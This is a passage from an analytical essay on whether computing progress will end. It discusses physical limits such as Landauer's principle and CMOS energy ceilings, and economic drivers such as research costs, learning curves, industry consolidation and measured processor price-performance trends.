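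Buyers might not notice the end of innovation at once. Splitting Infinity estimates that manufacturers in any country can copy chip technology once it is about ten years old. If the best chips stopped improving, more companies would learn to make them, competition would reduce profit margins, and owners could keep their machines for decades. Computing would keep getting cheaper for some years before its cost flattened.

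### Industries that levelled off

A technology can be economically important and still stop improving exponentially, as airliner speeds show. The Douglas DC-3 cruised at about 300 km/h when it entered service in 1936, and the Boeing 707 cruised at about 900 km/h in 1958. Speed had tripled in 22 years, doubling about every 14 years. At that rate, the Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, would cruise at more than 12,000 km/h, but it cruises at about 900 km/h. Speeds stalled even though demand grew, from roughly 300 million airline passengers in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019.

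Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, so flying faster uses far more fuel. Concorde showed that the barrier to faster airliners was economic. It carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned so much fuel and made so much noise that only 14 entered airline service. Manufacturers spent their money on making airliners safer, cheaper to run and more fuel-efficient, because airlines would pay for those improvements.

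The efficiency of electricity generation levelled off and then jumped. American steam power stations turned about 4% of their fuel's energy into electricity in 1900 and about a third by the 1960s. The average coal plant has hardly improved since, although the whole economy depends on electricity. Engineers did better by using the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine, and the best such plants now exceed 60%. That is less than double the earlier figure, and no future plant can double it again because efficiency cannot exceed 100%.

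These cases show that a vital technology need not keep improving exponentially. They are a poor guide to when computing will level off, because transport must carry passengers of a fixed size, while computing can improve by shrinking its switches. To judge how far computing can go, we have to look at the physics of switches and wires.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy that a computer needs to erase a bit. A bit has two possible states, 0 and 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k · ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The entropy of the bit therefore falls by

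k · ln 2 − k · ln 1 = k · ln 2

The second law of thermodynamics forbids a fall in total entropy, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the bit loses. At temperature T, this means that they must receive heat of at least

E = kT · ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lloyd (1999), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains the same result without the second law. The basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so the information in an erased bit must move either to another part of the computer or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Markov notes that experimenters confirmed Landauer's principle in 2012.

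Chips use far more energy than this. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collected typical figures for CMOS, the kind of silicon circuit in nearly all modern chips. The last column compares each figure with the Landauer limit.

| Operation | Energy in joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
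| Sending a bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 210 million |
| Reading or writing a bit in main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |
| Sending a bit to another chip | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ | 350 million to 3.5 billion |

Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, so the multiples in the last three rows only give a sense of scale. They do show that a computer can use thousands of times more energy to fetch a number from memory than to switch a gate that processes it.

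### How far conventional transistors can go

A real transistor cannot work at the Landauer limit, because random heat would keep flipping it. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated a practical ceiling for CMOS chips by adding up the energy that transistors and wires use in one arithmetic operation:

E = Q · N + C · L · N · V²

Here Q is the energy per transistor switch and N is the number of switches per operation. Each switch also charges at least one wire, and the energy this takes depends on the wire's capacitance per metre (C), its length (L) and the supply voltage (V).

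For each quantity, they chose a range of values that future chips might reach. A reliable switch might need between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. An operation on 4-bit numbers might take 30 to 3,000 switches, because even a minimal multiplier has about 300 transistors and a real chip needs more to control it. The voltage, now about 0.7 volts, might fall to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. Capacitance per metre is harder to improve and stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022, but they optimistically allowed for a tenfold reduction.

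Random draws from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4-bit precision. An operation on 16-bit numbers needs about 16 times as much energy, so the ceiling at that precision is about 2.9 × 10¹⁴. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, so efficiency could improve about 207-fold before reaching the ceiling. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

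Rahman found that the energy efficiency of AI hardware grew by 40% a year. If that rate continued from the H100's release in 2022, a 207-fold improvement would take about 16 years, until around 2038. A 40-fold improvement would come around 2033 and a 1,000-fold improvement around 2043. This estimate of a ceiling is especially useful because it applies to the technology in general use and comes with a margin of error.

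An energy ceiling also limits how cheap computation can become. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If chips became free but electricity kept its price, the same computation would cost $3,000 at the H100's efficiency and about $15 at an efficiency 207 times higher. Computation per dollar could therefore rise about 2,200-fold before reaching this limit, which would take 19 years at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year. The true limit is lower because chips and buildings will never be free.

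All these figures assume digital CMOS chips that keep memory and logic apart and turn the energy of each switching operation into heat. They exclude optical links, computing inside memory and circuits that recover their energy. Ho and colleagues have therefore estimated the ceiling of one technology, and a different technology could have a higher one.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's principle applies only to operations that destroy information. An AND gate destroys information because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so a 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. A Toffoli gate avoids this loss. It has three inputs, passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. With the third input set to 0, the third output is the AND of the other two, and applying a second Toffoli gate to the outputs restores the original inputs. Charles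 Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps like this can perform any computation, so in principle computation has no minimum energy requirement.

The practical gains are much less certain. Lloyd reports that electronic circuits based on reversible logic use considerably less energy than conventional ones. But a reversible computer has to keep its intermediate results, and it dissipates at least kT · ln 2 of energy for each error it corrects. Engineers also have to charge and discharge a circuit gently, which usually means slowly, to recover its energy. Markov describes superconducting circuits that ran below the Landauer limit at 4 kelvin but apparently could not be made large enough to be useful. He also points out that conventional chips lose 30% to 60% of their energy in wires and the repeaters that boost their signals. Reversible logic would not remove that loss, since moving a bit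 erases nothing.

The most recent result near the limit also comes from a very cold device. TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* reports on physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who stored a bit in the position of a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconducting film. In September 2026 they estimated that erasing the bit would take about five times as much energy as the Landauer limit at 4.2 kelvin. They measured the energy lost as they rocked the whirlpool back and forth, then used simulations to estimate the energy needed for an actual erasure. One of the paper's three reviewers opposed publication because the team had inferred the work done instead of measuring it.

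The estimate also leaves out refrigeration. The Landauer limit is 71 times lower at 4.2 kelvin than at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator would multiply the device's energy use by 300/4.2, the same factor of 71. The device would therefore use at least five times the room-temperature limit, and much more with a real refrigerator. Cooling a computer cannot bring its total energy use below the Landauer limit at room temperature, but if engineers could build whole computers this way, they would still be thousands of times more efficient than today's gates.

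### Distant limits and affordable paths

Physics permits far faster computers than engineers know how to build. Lloyd calculated the limits for an "ultimate laptop" of one kilogram and one litre. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. If all the laptop's mass becomes energy, E = mc² gives 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The laptop could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

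Nobody could use such a machine. Its memory would be a plasma at several hundred million degrees, and removing errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd also considered ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, which could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. He stressed that there was no guarantee of ever reaching these limits.

Volkan Gurses's article "How far can we push computing?" gave the optimists' reply in October 2026. MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026) introduces it with the argument that the easy gains from shrinking transistors have stalled but the laws of physics leave plenty of room. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary (2026), current technology is about 35 orders of magnitude below the theoretical speed limit. That is 116 doublings, or more than 230 years of Moore's law. Energy is the nearest limit, since today's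 chips are less than six orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit. The article treats the gap in speed as the hardest to close.

This reply refutes the claim that physics is about to end all progress in computing, but it doesn't help much with forecasting. Ho and colleagues expect conventional transistors to cover only a little over two of the nearly six orders of magnitude in energy. Markov calls limits like Lloyd's too loose to affect practical computers, and the dates people derive from them vary widely. He cites two calculations that Moore's law would last another 150 and 600 years, made when the industry itself forecast 10 to 20. Physics Today's *the ultimate speed limit for computers* reports an estimate of 75 years by Lev Levitin, one of the physicists who derived the quantum limit on speed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought that extremely optimistic and expected no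 more than 20.

Engineers have also got around limits that once looked firm. Light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres can print details no smaller than about 69 nanometres, according to the usual rule for how sharply a lens can focus. Chipmakers used this light to print smaller details for several process generations, partly by distorting the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image came out right. Markov advises examining the assumptions behind a limit before treating it as final.

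The limits he considers most restrictive involve distance. Wires have caused most of the delay in chips since about 2000, and when he wrote, 50% to 80% of the gates in high-performance chips only boosted signals. Distance also restricts parallel computing. In t steps, a signal on a flat chip can reach a number of processors proportional to t², and each can perform at most t steps, so the total work is at most proportional to t³. A job of T steps therefore takes at least about T^(1/3) steps, however many processors share it. In three dimensions the minimum is about T^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a job of 10¹² steps would need at least 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a solid block. Stacking circuits helps, but does not allow the unlimited speed-up in Gustafson's formula.

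Even where physics allows an improvement, somebody has to manufacture it at a price buyers will pay. Anton Persson and Tara Peña, who develop transistors from materials a few atoms thick, told Live Science (*How small can a transistor get?*) that researchers have already made devices in which a single atom controls the current, though the rest of each device is still much larger. They think that making billions of transistors reliably and cheaply is often much harder than making one in a laboratory. They expect silicon transistors to keep shrinking over the next decade, but more slowly than before.

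A long series of improvements also has to pay for itself along the way. Suppose, for illustration, that the next doubling of performance costs $100 billion and that each later one costs 41% more than the last, as Rock's law implies if performance doubles every two years. Suppose too that the world economy produces $100 trillion a year and grows by 3% annually. After 24 doublings, the next one would cost a full year of world output. Computers would by then be about 17 million times faster, and Lloyd's limit would still be more than 90 doublings away.

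## The case that progress lasts only while it is funded and coordinated

Chips could stop improving long before they reach a physical limit, because somebody has to pay for every improvement. On this third view, Moore's law has held because companies chose to work towards a shared target and spent what it took to meet it, and they can drop the target once it costs more than it earns. The historian Chris Miller writes in *Are we reaching the limits of Moore's Law?* that the chip designer Jim Keller sees a clear path to packing transistors 50 times more densely, or between five and six more doublings. Many people are nevertheless betting that the necessary techniques will not be economical.

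### A forecast that companies planned around

A company designing a memory chip has to guess what its rivals will be selling several years later, when the chip is ready. If every company expects density to double in two years, each funds the research it needs to keep up, and density does double. The Computer History Museum's *2015* describes Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy of this kind. Moore wanted to encourage customers to use the most advanced chips, but chipmakers came to treat his forecast as a benchmark they had to meet.

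This happened later than people often assume. Moore told Mollick that in 1975 he didn't think "anybody was planning their business around it". Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with him, made the law famous in two magazine articles in 1977. Noyce reprinted Moore's graph without mentioning that Moore had plotted only chips close to the limit of what factories could make, so his readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth. The graph had no points for 1965 to 1968 because designers had not yet found products that needed so many components.

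Mollick thinks foreign competition then set the pace. From 1976 to 1979 the Japanese government brought five electronics companies together in a research programme and paid about $250 million, 40% of the cost. The companies concentrated on memory chips, which were simple to design and sold in huge numbers. For the 64-kilobit generation, most American manufacturers tried experimental techniques that would also prepare them for the next generation, and ran into delays. The Japanese companies improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three-quarters of the world market for this type of memory.

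Mollick argues that before Japanese companies entered the market, the American delays would have postponed the whole generation of chips. This is good evidence that the pace depended on people as well as physics, since the chip was clearly possible but an industry with fewer competitors would have delivered it late. But the same episode supports the first position too, because the companies kept to the schedule out of fear of one another. A company that fell behind had to sell at prices its faster rivals had already pushed down, and one that tried to leap ahead risked ending up in the same position. Under this pressure, the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s.

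### The industry's roadmap

A new process generation requires new machines, chemicals and test equipment that are all ready at about the same time. A supplier that finishes early has nobody to sell to, and one that finishes late delays everyone else. In 1992 the American industry association tried to coordinate them with a shared plan, the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government worked on it, according to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). The plan started from features of 0.5 micrometres in 1992 and called for 0.35 by 1995, 0.25 by 1998 and 0.18 by 2001. Each step cut feature size by about 30%, enough to double density.

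Organisations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined the roadmap effort in 1997, and the first international edition appeared a year later (Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, *Issue of ITRS*). The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS, 2001) covered the next 15 years. It set out what each generation would require, which helped suppliers decide what to develop before any customer had placed an order and showed researchers which problems still had no solution.

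The plan did not dictate the pace, however. The ITRS found in its 1998 and 1999 editions that new generations were arriving at least a year sooner than the 1997 plan had assumed. If companies had only been following the plan, they would have had no reason to beat it. The trend was also more than thirty years old when the first roadmap appeared, so the roadmap did not start it. Coordination probably mattered more as manufacturing became more complicated and no single company could develop everything it needed.

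The industry abandoned the roadmap around 2016. MIT Technology Review reported that Intel had postponed its next generation of transistors from 2016 to late 2017 and planned longer gaps between later ones. *The chips are down for Moore's law* (Nature, 2016) reported that the industry would soon stop pursuing the law. In the roadmap's final edition, the industry accepted that the needs of particular applications, rather than smaller transistors alone, should guide chip design. A new roadmap for devices and complete systems replaced it. Intel was already struggling to keep to the schedule, so the end of the roadmap looks more like a result of the slowdown than its cause.

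### Eighteen times as many researchers

Keeping to the schedule took more and more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They started from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity is constant, a fixed number of researchers can keep density growing exponentially forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. Kurzweil makes a similar assumption about spending in his model.

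In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues tested this for 1971 to 2014. They assumed that transistor counts grew at a constant 35% a year, compounded continuously, which means doubling every two years. To measure effort, they collected the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment manufacturers from around the world. They divided this spending by the average income of men with a university degree to get the number of researchers it could have paid for. Dividing by pay rather than by consumer prices accounts for the rise in researchers' salaries as an economy grows. It also gives less weight to less talented researchers, as long as companies pay them less.

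This effective number of researchers rose 18-fold while transistor counts kept growing at the same rate, so research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. If productivity had stayed constant, transistor counts would have been doubling about every six weeks by 2014.

The size of the increase depends on which research is counted, and this can be hard to decide. For example, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors in 1970, but only 8% were in 2010. Bloom and colleagues found an 8-fold increase when they counted each company's spending in proportion to its semiconductor patents, and a 26-fold increase with a broader definition. Intel's spending alone rose 347-fold, but this mostly reflects its growth from a small start-up that accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

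Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result depends on the definition of an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that each one raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea added a fixed number of transistors instead, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold. This is a fair criticism of Bloom and colleagues' title, and they themselves suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be more accurate. But it hardly affects the dispute over whether the exponential growth described by Moore's law can continue.

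Guzey and colleagues also show how different assumptions could reverse the result. They start with the 8-fold estimate and halve it because companies now use semiconductor research for many products besides processors, such as sensors and solar cells. They then divide by four, assuming that the most talented people have left for software and other fields, and halve the result again because old companies are slow and bureaucratic. Effort would then have fallen by half, though they call it extremely unlikely that effort even stayed constant.

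The last two adjustments matter less for funding than for the supply of ideas. A company that needs twice as many researchers because it has become bureaucratic still has to pay them. Research on solar cells, however, shouldn't count. A fourfold to 18-fold increase therefore seems a reasonable range for the research that chipmakers had to fund. There were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so each took between 7% and 14% more research effort than the one before.

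Rising effort alone does not mean that progress must end, as *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* points out. Suppose that density, A, grows according to

(dA/dt)/A = α · S · A^(−β)

where S is the number of researchers, α is a constant and β describes how quickly further progress gets harder. The figures from Bloom and colleagues imply a β of about 0.19. If S stops growing, the doubling time lengthens steadily:

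doubling time after t years ≈ 2 × (1 + 0.068 · t)

Ten years later a doubling takes about 3.4 years, and after twenty years it takes 4.7. Density still grows about 80-fold over those twenty years, compared with about 1,000-fold if the number of researchers had kept rising. With flat funding, progress would therefore start to slow almost at once, but improvement would continue for a very long time.

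### What happens when production stops growing

Chipmakers also learn from manufacturing. Wright's law, named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, is the observation that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, which is everything made so far. If C is the cost of one unit and X is cumulative production, then

C = a · X^(−b)

where a is a constant and b measures how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is about 0.51, for example, every doubling makes the product 30% cheaper.

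Wright's law does not mention time, whereas Moore's law is about nothing else. Devendra Sahal, who studied how technologies develop, showed how one can produce the other. Suppose yearly production grows exponentially, so that it equals q₀ · e^(gt) at time t, where q₀ is production at time zero and g is the growth rate. Adding up all past production gives

X = (q₀/g) · e^(gt)

Cumulative production therefore grows at the same rate as yearly production. Putting this into Wright's law gives

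C = C₀ · e^(−bgt)

where C₀ is the cost at time zero. The cost now falls exponentially with time, at the constant rate bg. It looks like a law about the calendar, although time itself does nothing.

The difference appears when production stops growing. If it stays at q₀ from time zero onwards, cumulative production rises along a straight line:

X = (q₀/g) · (1 + gt)

C = C₀ · (1 + gt)^(−b)

The next table assumes that production had been doubling every year and that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 30%. The cost at time zero is 100.

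| Years after time zero | Cost if production keeps doubling | Cost if production stays level | Yearly fall in cost at level production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 30% |
| 5 | 17 | 46 | 8% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 34 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.08 | 25 | 2% |

In the third column, factories keep producing at the same rate, and nobody has reached a physical limit. Costs fall more slowly because each doubling of cumulative production takes longer than the last. The first doubling after time zero takes 1.4 years, the second 2.9 and the third 5.8. If production halved every year instead, all future production would only equal all past production. Cumulative production could then double only once more, so the cost could never fall by more than another 30%.

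Sahal's result implies that a learning curve produces exponentially falling costs only while production grows exponentially. Some advocates of the learning curve nevertheless see it as proof that progress is inevitable. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* cites the chip-industry executive Wally Rhines, who argues that the cost of a switch keeps falling however engineers achieve it, because it always has. On this view, Moore's law was never a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Soviet engineers with no contact with the West would also have reduced costs exponentially. But they too would have needed exponentially growing production, and therefore somebody to buy or order the chips.

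Falling prices can create some of that demand. If prices follow costs and the price elasticity is ε, production is proportional to X^(bε). Growth is then exponential only if bε is at least 1, which at a 30% learning rate means an elasticity of about 1.94. At an elasticity of 1.5, a yearly fall in cost of 30% would shrink to about 13% after ten years. To sustain the 30% rate, new uses would have to add buyers at every price. Wright's law is also limited as evidence about causes, because production and cost each affect the other. While both change exponentially, researchers cannot tell from the data how much of the improvement came from experience and how much from research that would have happened anyway.

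### The loop in reverse

If new buyers pay for better chips, losing buyers should slow improvement. Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth argue in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* that this has already happened to universal processors, which can run any program. As these processors improve more slowly, fewer people buy new ones, so manufacturers have less money for the next improvement and progress slows further. Performance per dollar grew by 48% a year in the early 2000s, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013.

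The slowdown also strengthens the case for buying specialised chips, which do fewer things than universal processors but do them faster. A specialised chip that is twice as fast keeps its lead for less than two years if universal processors improve by 48% a year, but for nine years if they improve by 8%. The slower rate gives the buyer much longer to recover the cost of designing the chip and preparing to manufacture it, which was about $80 million with the newest technology in 2018.

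Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many specialised chips a customer would need for the investment to pay off:

| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | Chips needed when universal processors improve by 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |

When universal processors were improving quickly, a specialized chip was often not worth pursuing, even for a hundredfold advantage. After that improvement slowed, many more customers could justify a chip of their own. Each customer who switches takes away money that might have improved universal processors, which makes switching more attractive to the next customer.

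Electric motors offer a precedent for replacing a universal design with specialised ones. The working-paper version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* describes a universal home motor that people could attach to different appliances. Hamilton-Beach sold it for $11.50 around 1917, while a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. If universal motors had improved as fast as processors later did, one design might have ended up in every appliance. They improved more slowly, and manufacturers developed separate motors for fans, sewing machines and blenders. Intel made the opposite choice in 1969, developing a universal processor when the calculator company Busicom had asked for specialised chips.

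Some users are stuck with general-purpose chips, which improve more slowly. Databases gain little from specialised hardware, and a scientist with an unusual calculation needs too few chips to justify the cost of designing one. Thousands of small users might together need enough chips, but they would struggle to organise a joint order. Thompson and Spanuth acknowledge that cloud companies can help by paying for specialised chips and renting them out. Miller gives this point more weight, arguing that anyone can now rent time on AI hardware and that specialised chips have made AI cheaper and more widely available. Renting solves the problem for small users whose calculations suit the hardware, but not for people running databases.

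Another weakness of the argument is that universal and specialised chips can use the same manufacturing technology, and the calculations behind the table assume that they do. When an AI company buys accelerators, part of its money pays for factories and newer manufacturing processes that later improve ordinary processors too. Fragmentation therefore threatens shared chip design more than shared manufacturing. However, Thompson and Spanuth expect the last gains from miniaturisation to be expensive, so some users may not be able to afford chips made with the newest process.

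### Fewer companies at the leading edge

Twenty-five companies had a leading-edge chip factory in 2002–2003. Thompson and Spanuth counted only four in 2014–2016: Intel, Samsung, Taiwan's TSMC and GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries then announced that it would not develop the next generation, which left three.

Thompson and Spanuth think rising costs probably caused these departures. The cost of building a leading factory and developing its manufacturing process rose by about 13% a year, somewhat more slowly than Rock's law implies, while the chip market grew by only 5% a year. If the companies had shared the market equally, each survivor's share would have risen from 4% to 25%, or about 14% a year. Its sales would then have grown by almost 20% a year, enough to cover the rising costs. But the market was never evenly divided. Intel already had a dominant share, so it had much less to gain from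 the departures, and its fixed costs rose from 60% of its variable costs to more than 100% within a decade.

Consolidation can hide a shortage of demand for years, but only until one company is left. At the same growth rates, going from three companies to one would cover the gap between costs and sales for about 15 years, or until roughly 2033 counting from 2018. Thompson and Spanuth projected that the market would support only one leading manufacturer sometime between 2026 and 2032. They expected that companies would instead have to slow the release of new generations or find other ways to save money.

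In a concentrated industry, a few manufacturers and their main suppliers can plan together without a public roadmap, but one company's mistake affects a much larger share of the industry. In *A new era of computing is coming*, Bresniker, chief architect of Hewlett Packard Labs, credits collaboration between companies, universities and governments with sustaining Moore's law, but thinks it also left the industry with only a few chip designs. Investing in anything else made little economic sense while ordinary chips kept improving. The end of the shared target could therefore help rival technologies. His employer was developing some of them, so it stood to benefit.

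### Whether demand always comes back

Optimists reply that chipmakers have always found new buyers. In his 1965 article, Moore imagined home computers and "personal portable communications equipment", and both became enormous markets. Sales of personal computers paid for better processors for decades. When that market matured, smartphones created a new one, and AI developers then ordered accelerators and spent vast sums on data centres.

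Each older market slowed as people kept their devices longer. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were replacing their computers every five or six years instead of every four. If the number of owners stays the same, a change from four years to five and a half reduces yearly sales by 27%. Americans replaced their smartphones every 23 months in 2014 but every 31 months in 2018, which has almost the same effect. Without a new market, chipmakers would have had to finance more expensive factories from shrinking sales. AI provided one, and price-performance in the hardware it uses has grown far faster than the 8% a year that Thompson and Spanuth found for universal processors.

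The reply is therefore correct about new buyers, but they must also bring enough money. The chip market grew 5% a year from 1996 to 2016, or about 2.7-fold in total, during a period that included the spread of the internet and the whole rise of the smartphone. Costs rising at 13% a year would have grown about 11.5-fold over the same period. Even two of the largest new markets in the history of computing left a gap of more than fourfold, and the industry closed much of it by losing most of its leading manufacturers.

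AI could change this calculation by making the market grow much faster than 5% a year. But if costs keep rising at 13% a year, revenue from leading-edge chips has to grow about 3.4-fold every decade to support all three remaining companies. AI spending can provide that growth while it is rising quickly. Once it levels off, even at a very high level, either another source of growth has to replace it or new process generations have to come more slowly.

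## What happened to processors

Steady progress depends on new technologies replacing old ones in time and continuing to improve at the same rate. Processor technology has changed often enough, and has a long enough record, for us to test whether this happens.

### Putting a price on a calculation

An adding machine, a vacuum-tube computer and a laptop have no parts in common, so comparing them requires a shared unit. Statistical agencies often use hedonic regression, which estimates how much buyers pay for each feature of a product, such as its memory or clock speed. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus instead measured the work each machine could do. He rejected hedonic regression because the features that matter change over time and do not always affect performance proportionally.

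Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, describe how he did it. He counted the instructions a machine performed per second, allowed for how much each kind of instruction accomplished, and converted the result to operations on 32-bit numbers. To get the cost of owning the machine, he assumed a real interest rate of 10% a year, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. In simplified form, for a machine with price P that performs S standard operations per second,

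cost per operation = 0.2 · P / (2,000 · 3,600 · S)

A $1,000 computer that performs a billion standard operations per second costs $200 a year to own, and a trillion operations on it cost about three cents.

On this basis, Nordhaus found that computers had become between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times better than calculation by hand, depending on the standard used. In doublings, that range is only from about 41 to 46. His series also has a sharp break around the Second World War. In an earlier version, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), he estimated that efficiency had improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the war, which implies a doubling time of 30 years.

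This conflicts with the accounts of Kurzweil and Moravec, who trace rapid exponential growth back to about 1900. Moravec put the gain between 1900 and 1940 alone at a thousandfold. Estimates for this period depend heavily on assumptions about the speed and wages of clerks, so neither his figure nor Nordhaus's is precise. But if Nordhaus is even roughly right, the fast trend started with electronic computers, and mechanical calculators did not follow it. The trend is therefore evidence about electronics rather than about calculating machines in general.

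### Why clock speeds levelled off

The arithmetic behind Dennard scaling shows both how it allowed faster clocks and why it ended. The power that switching transistors use in each square millimetre of a chip is roughly proportional to

N · C · V² · f

where N is the number of transistors per square millimetre, C is the capacitance of each (the charge it takes to raise its voltage by one volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers make every length 0.7 times as long. N doubles and C falls to 0.7 of its old value. If they also lower V to 0.7 of its old value and raise f by a factor of 1.4, the product is about 2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 1.4, or 1. The chip has twice as many transistors, each runs 40% faster, and the chip is no hotter.

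This works only as long as the voltage keeps falling. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, and designers have to lower the threshold along with the supply voltage or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor with a lower threshold leaks more current when it is off. At room temperature, the leakage grows tenfold for every 60 millivolts or so that the threshold drops, even in an ideal conventional transistor. Lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.3 volts therefore multiplies the leakage by almost 50. The figure of 60 millivolts comes from the thermal motion of electrons, so making the transistor smaller does not reduce it.

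Early chips leaked so little current that designers could ignore it. By about 2004 they no longer could, and the voltage stopped falling in step with transistor size. With the voltage fixed, raising the clock speed by 40% in each generation would double the heat per square millimetre. Even if the clock speed were fixed too, the heat would rise by 40% per generation. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and twenty years later the company's fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts. If clock speeds had doubled every two years, it would have reached almost 3,900 gigahertz.

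### What multicore chips recovered

Designers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on one chip. Two slower cores can do more work than one fast core for the same power, because a slower core can also run at a lower voltage. If voltage falls in proportion to clock speed, power falls with the cube of the speed. A core at 80% of full speed then uses 51% of the power, and two such cores do 1.6 times the work of one full-speed core for about the same power. This method stops working when the voltage is so low that transistors become unreliable.

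To find out how much this recovered, Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022, using scores from a set of real programs that computer makers run to compare their machines. A "speed" score measures how quickly a machine finishes one task, and a "rate" score measures how many copies of a task it can complete in a given time. The programs changed twice over the period, so Coyle and Hampton linked each version to the next through machines that had run both. For example, one Cisco server scored 83 on a 2006 speed test and 9.86 on its 2017 successor, so they multiplied the newer scores by 83/9.86.

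Speed scores began to improve more slowly around 2005, when clock speeds stalled. Rate scores kept improving at about their old pace until around 2015. Multicore chips therefore kept the trend going for about ten more years, but only for work that can be divided among cores.

Buyers did less well than these scores suggest. Coyle and Hampton matched the scores to chip prices, adjusted for inflation, and estimated how fast the cost of computation fell in each period. They give the rates as changes in a base-10 logarithm. Converted to ordinary percentages, the yearly growth in computation per dollar was:

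| Test | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, rate | 80% | 29% | 12% |
| Whole numbers, speed | 29% | 15% | 6% |
| Decimal numbers, rate | 82% | 27% | 10% |
| Decimal numbers, speed | 43% | 21% | −13% |

Growth slowed on every test in both later periods, although the 6% figure and the slowdowns leading to it are too uncertain to distinguish from no change. After 2005, rate scores kept pace per chip but not per dollar, which suggests that buyers paid more for chips with more cores.

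The figures have some weaknesses. Most of the tested machines are expensive servers rather than home computers or phones. Some of the prices come from online shops, and shortages during the pandemic may have made the last period look worse. Rate and speed should also have improved together while chips had only one core, so the wide gap between them before 2005 probably reflects which machines manufacturers chose to test. The slowdown is probably real, because it also appears in other data. Katja Grace (2017), using graphics chips and a different set of processor tests, found that computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years, but that the same gain was now taking about twelve.

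The record looks better if it includes graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations side by side. Computation per dollar on GPUs grew by 39% a year from 2006 to 2015 and 21% a year from 2015 to 2022. Nobody knows how much of the world's computing ran on GPUs, so Coyle and Hampton tried several possible shares. Overall computation per dollar grew by 4% a year after 2015 if the GPU share rose to 5% by 2022, and by 21% a year if it rose to 50%. By this measure, GPUs kept progress going, but mostly for people whose work suited them, and their own improvement was also slowing.

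### Energy per calculation

Energy efficiency also improved more slowly once voltages stopped falling. Jonathan Koomey, an energy analyst, and his colleagues found in 2010 that the number of computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1950s. When he and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data in 2016, they found that the doubling time after 2000 was about 2.6 years. Efficiency improves about 83-fold in a decade at the earlier rate and about 14-fold at the later one.

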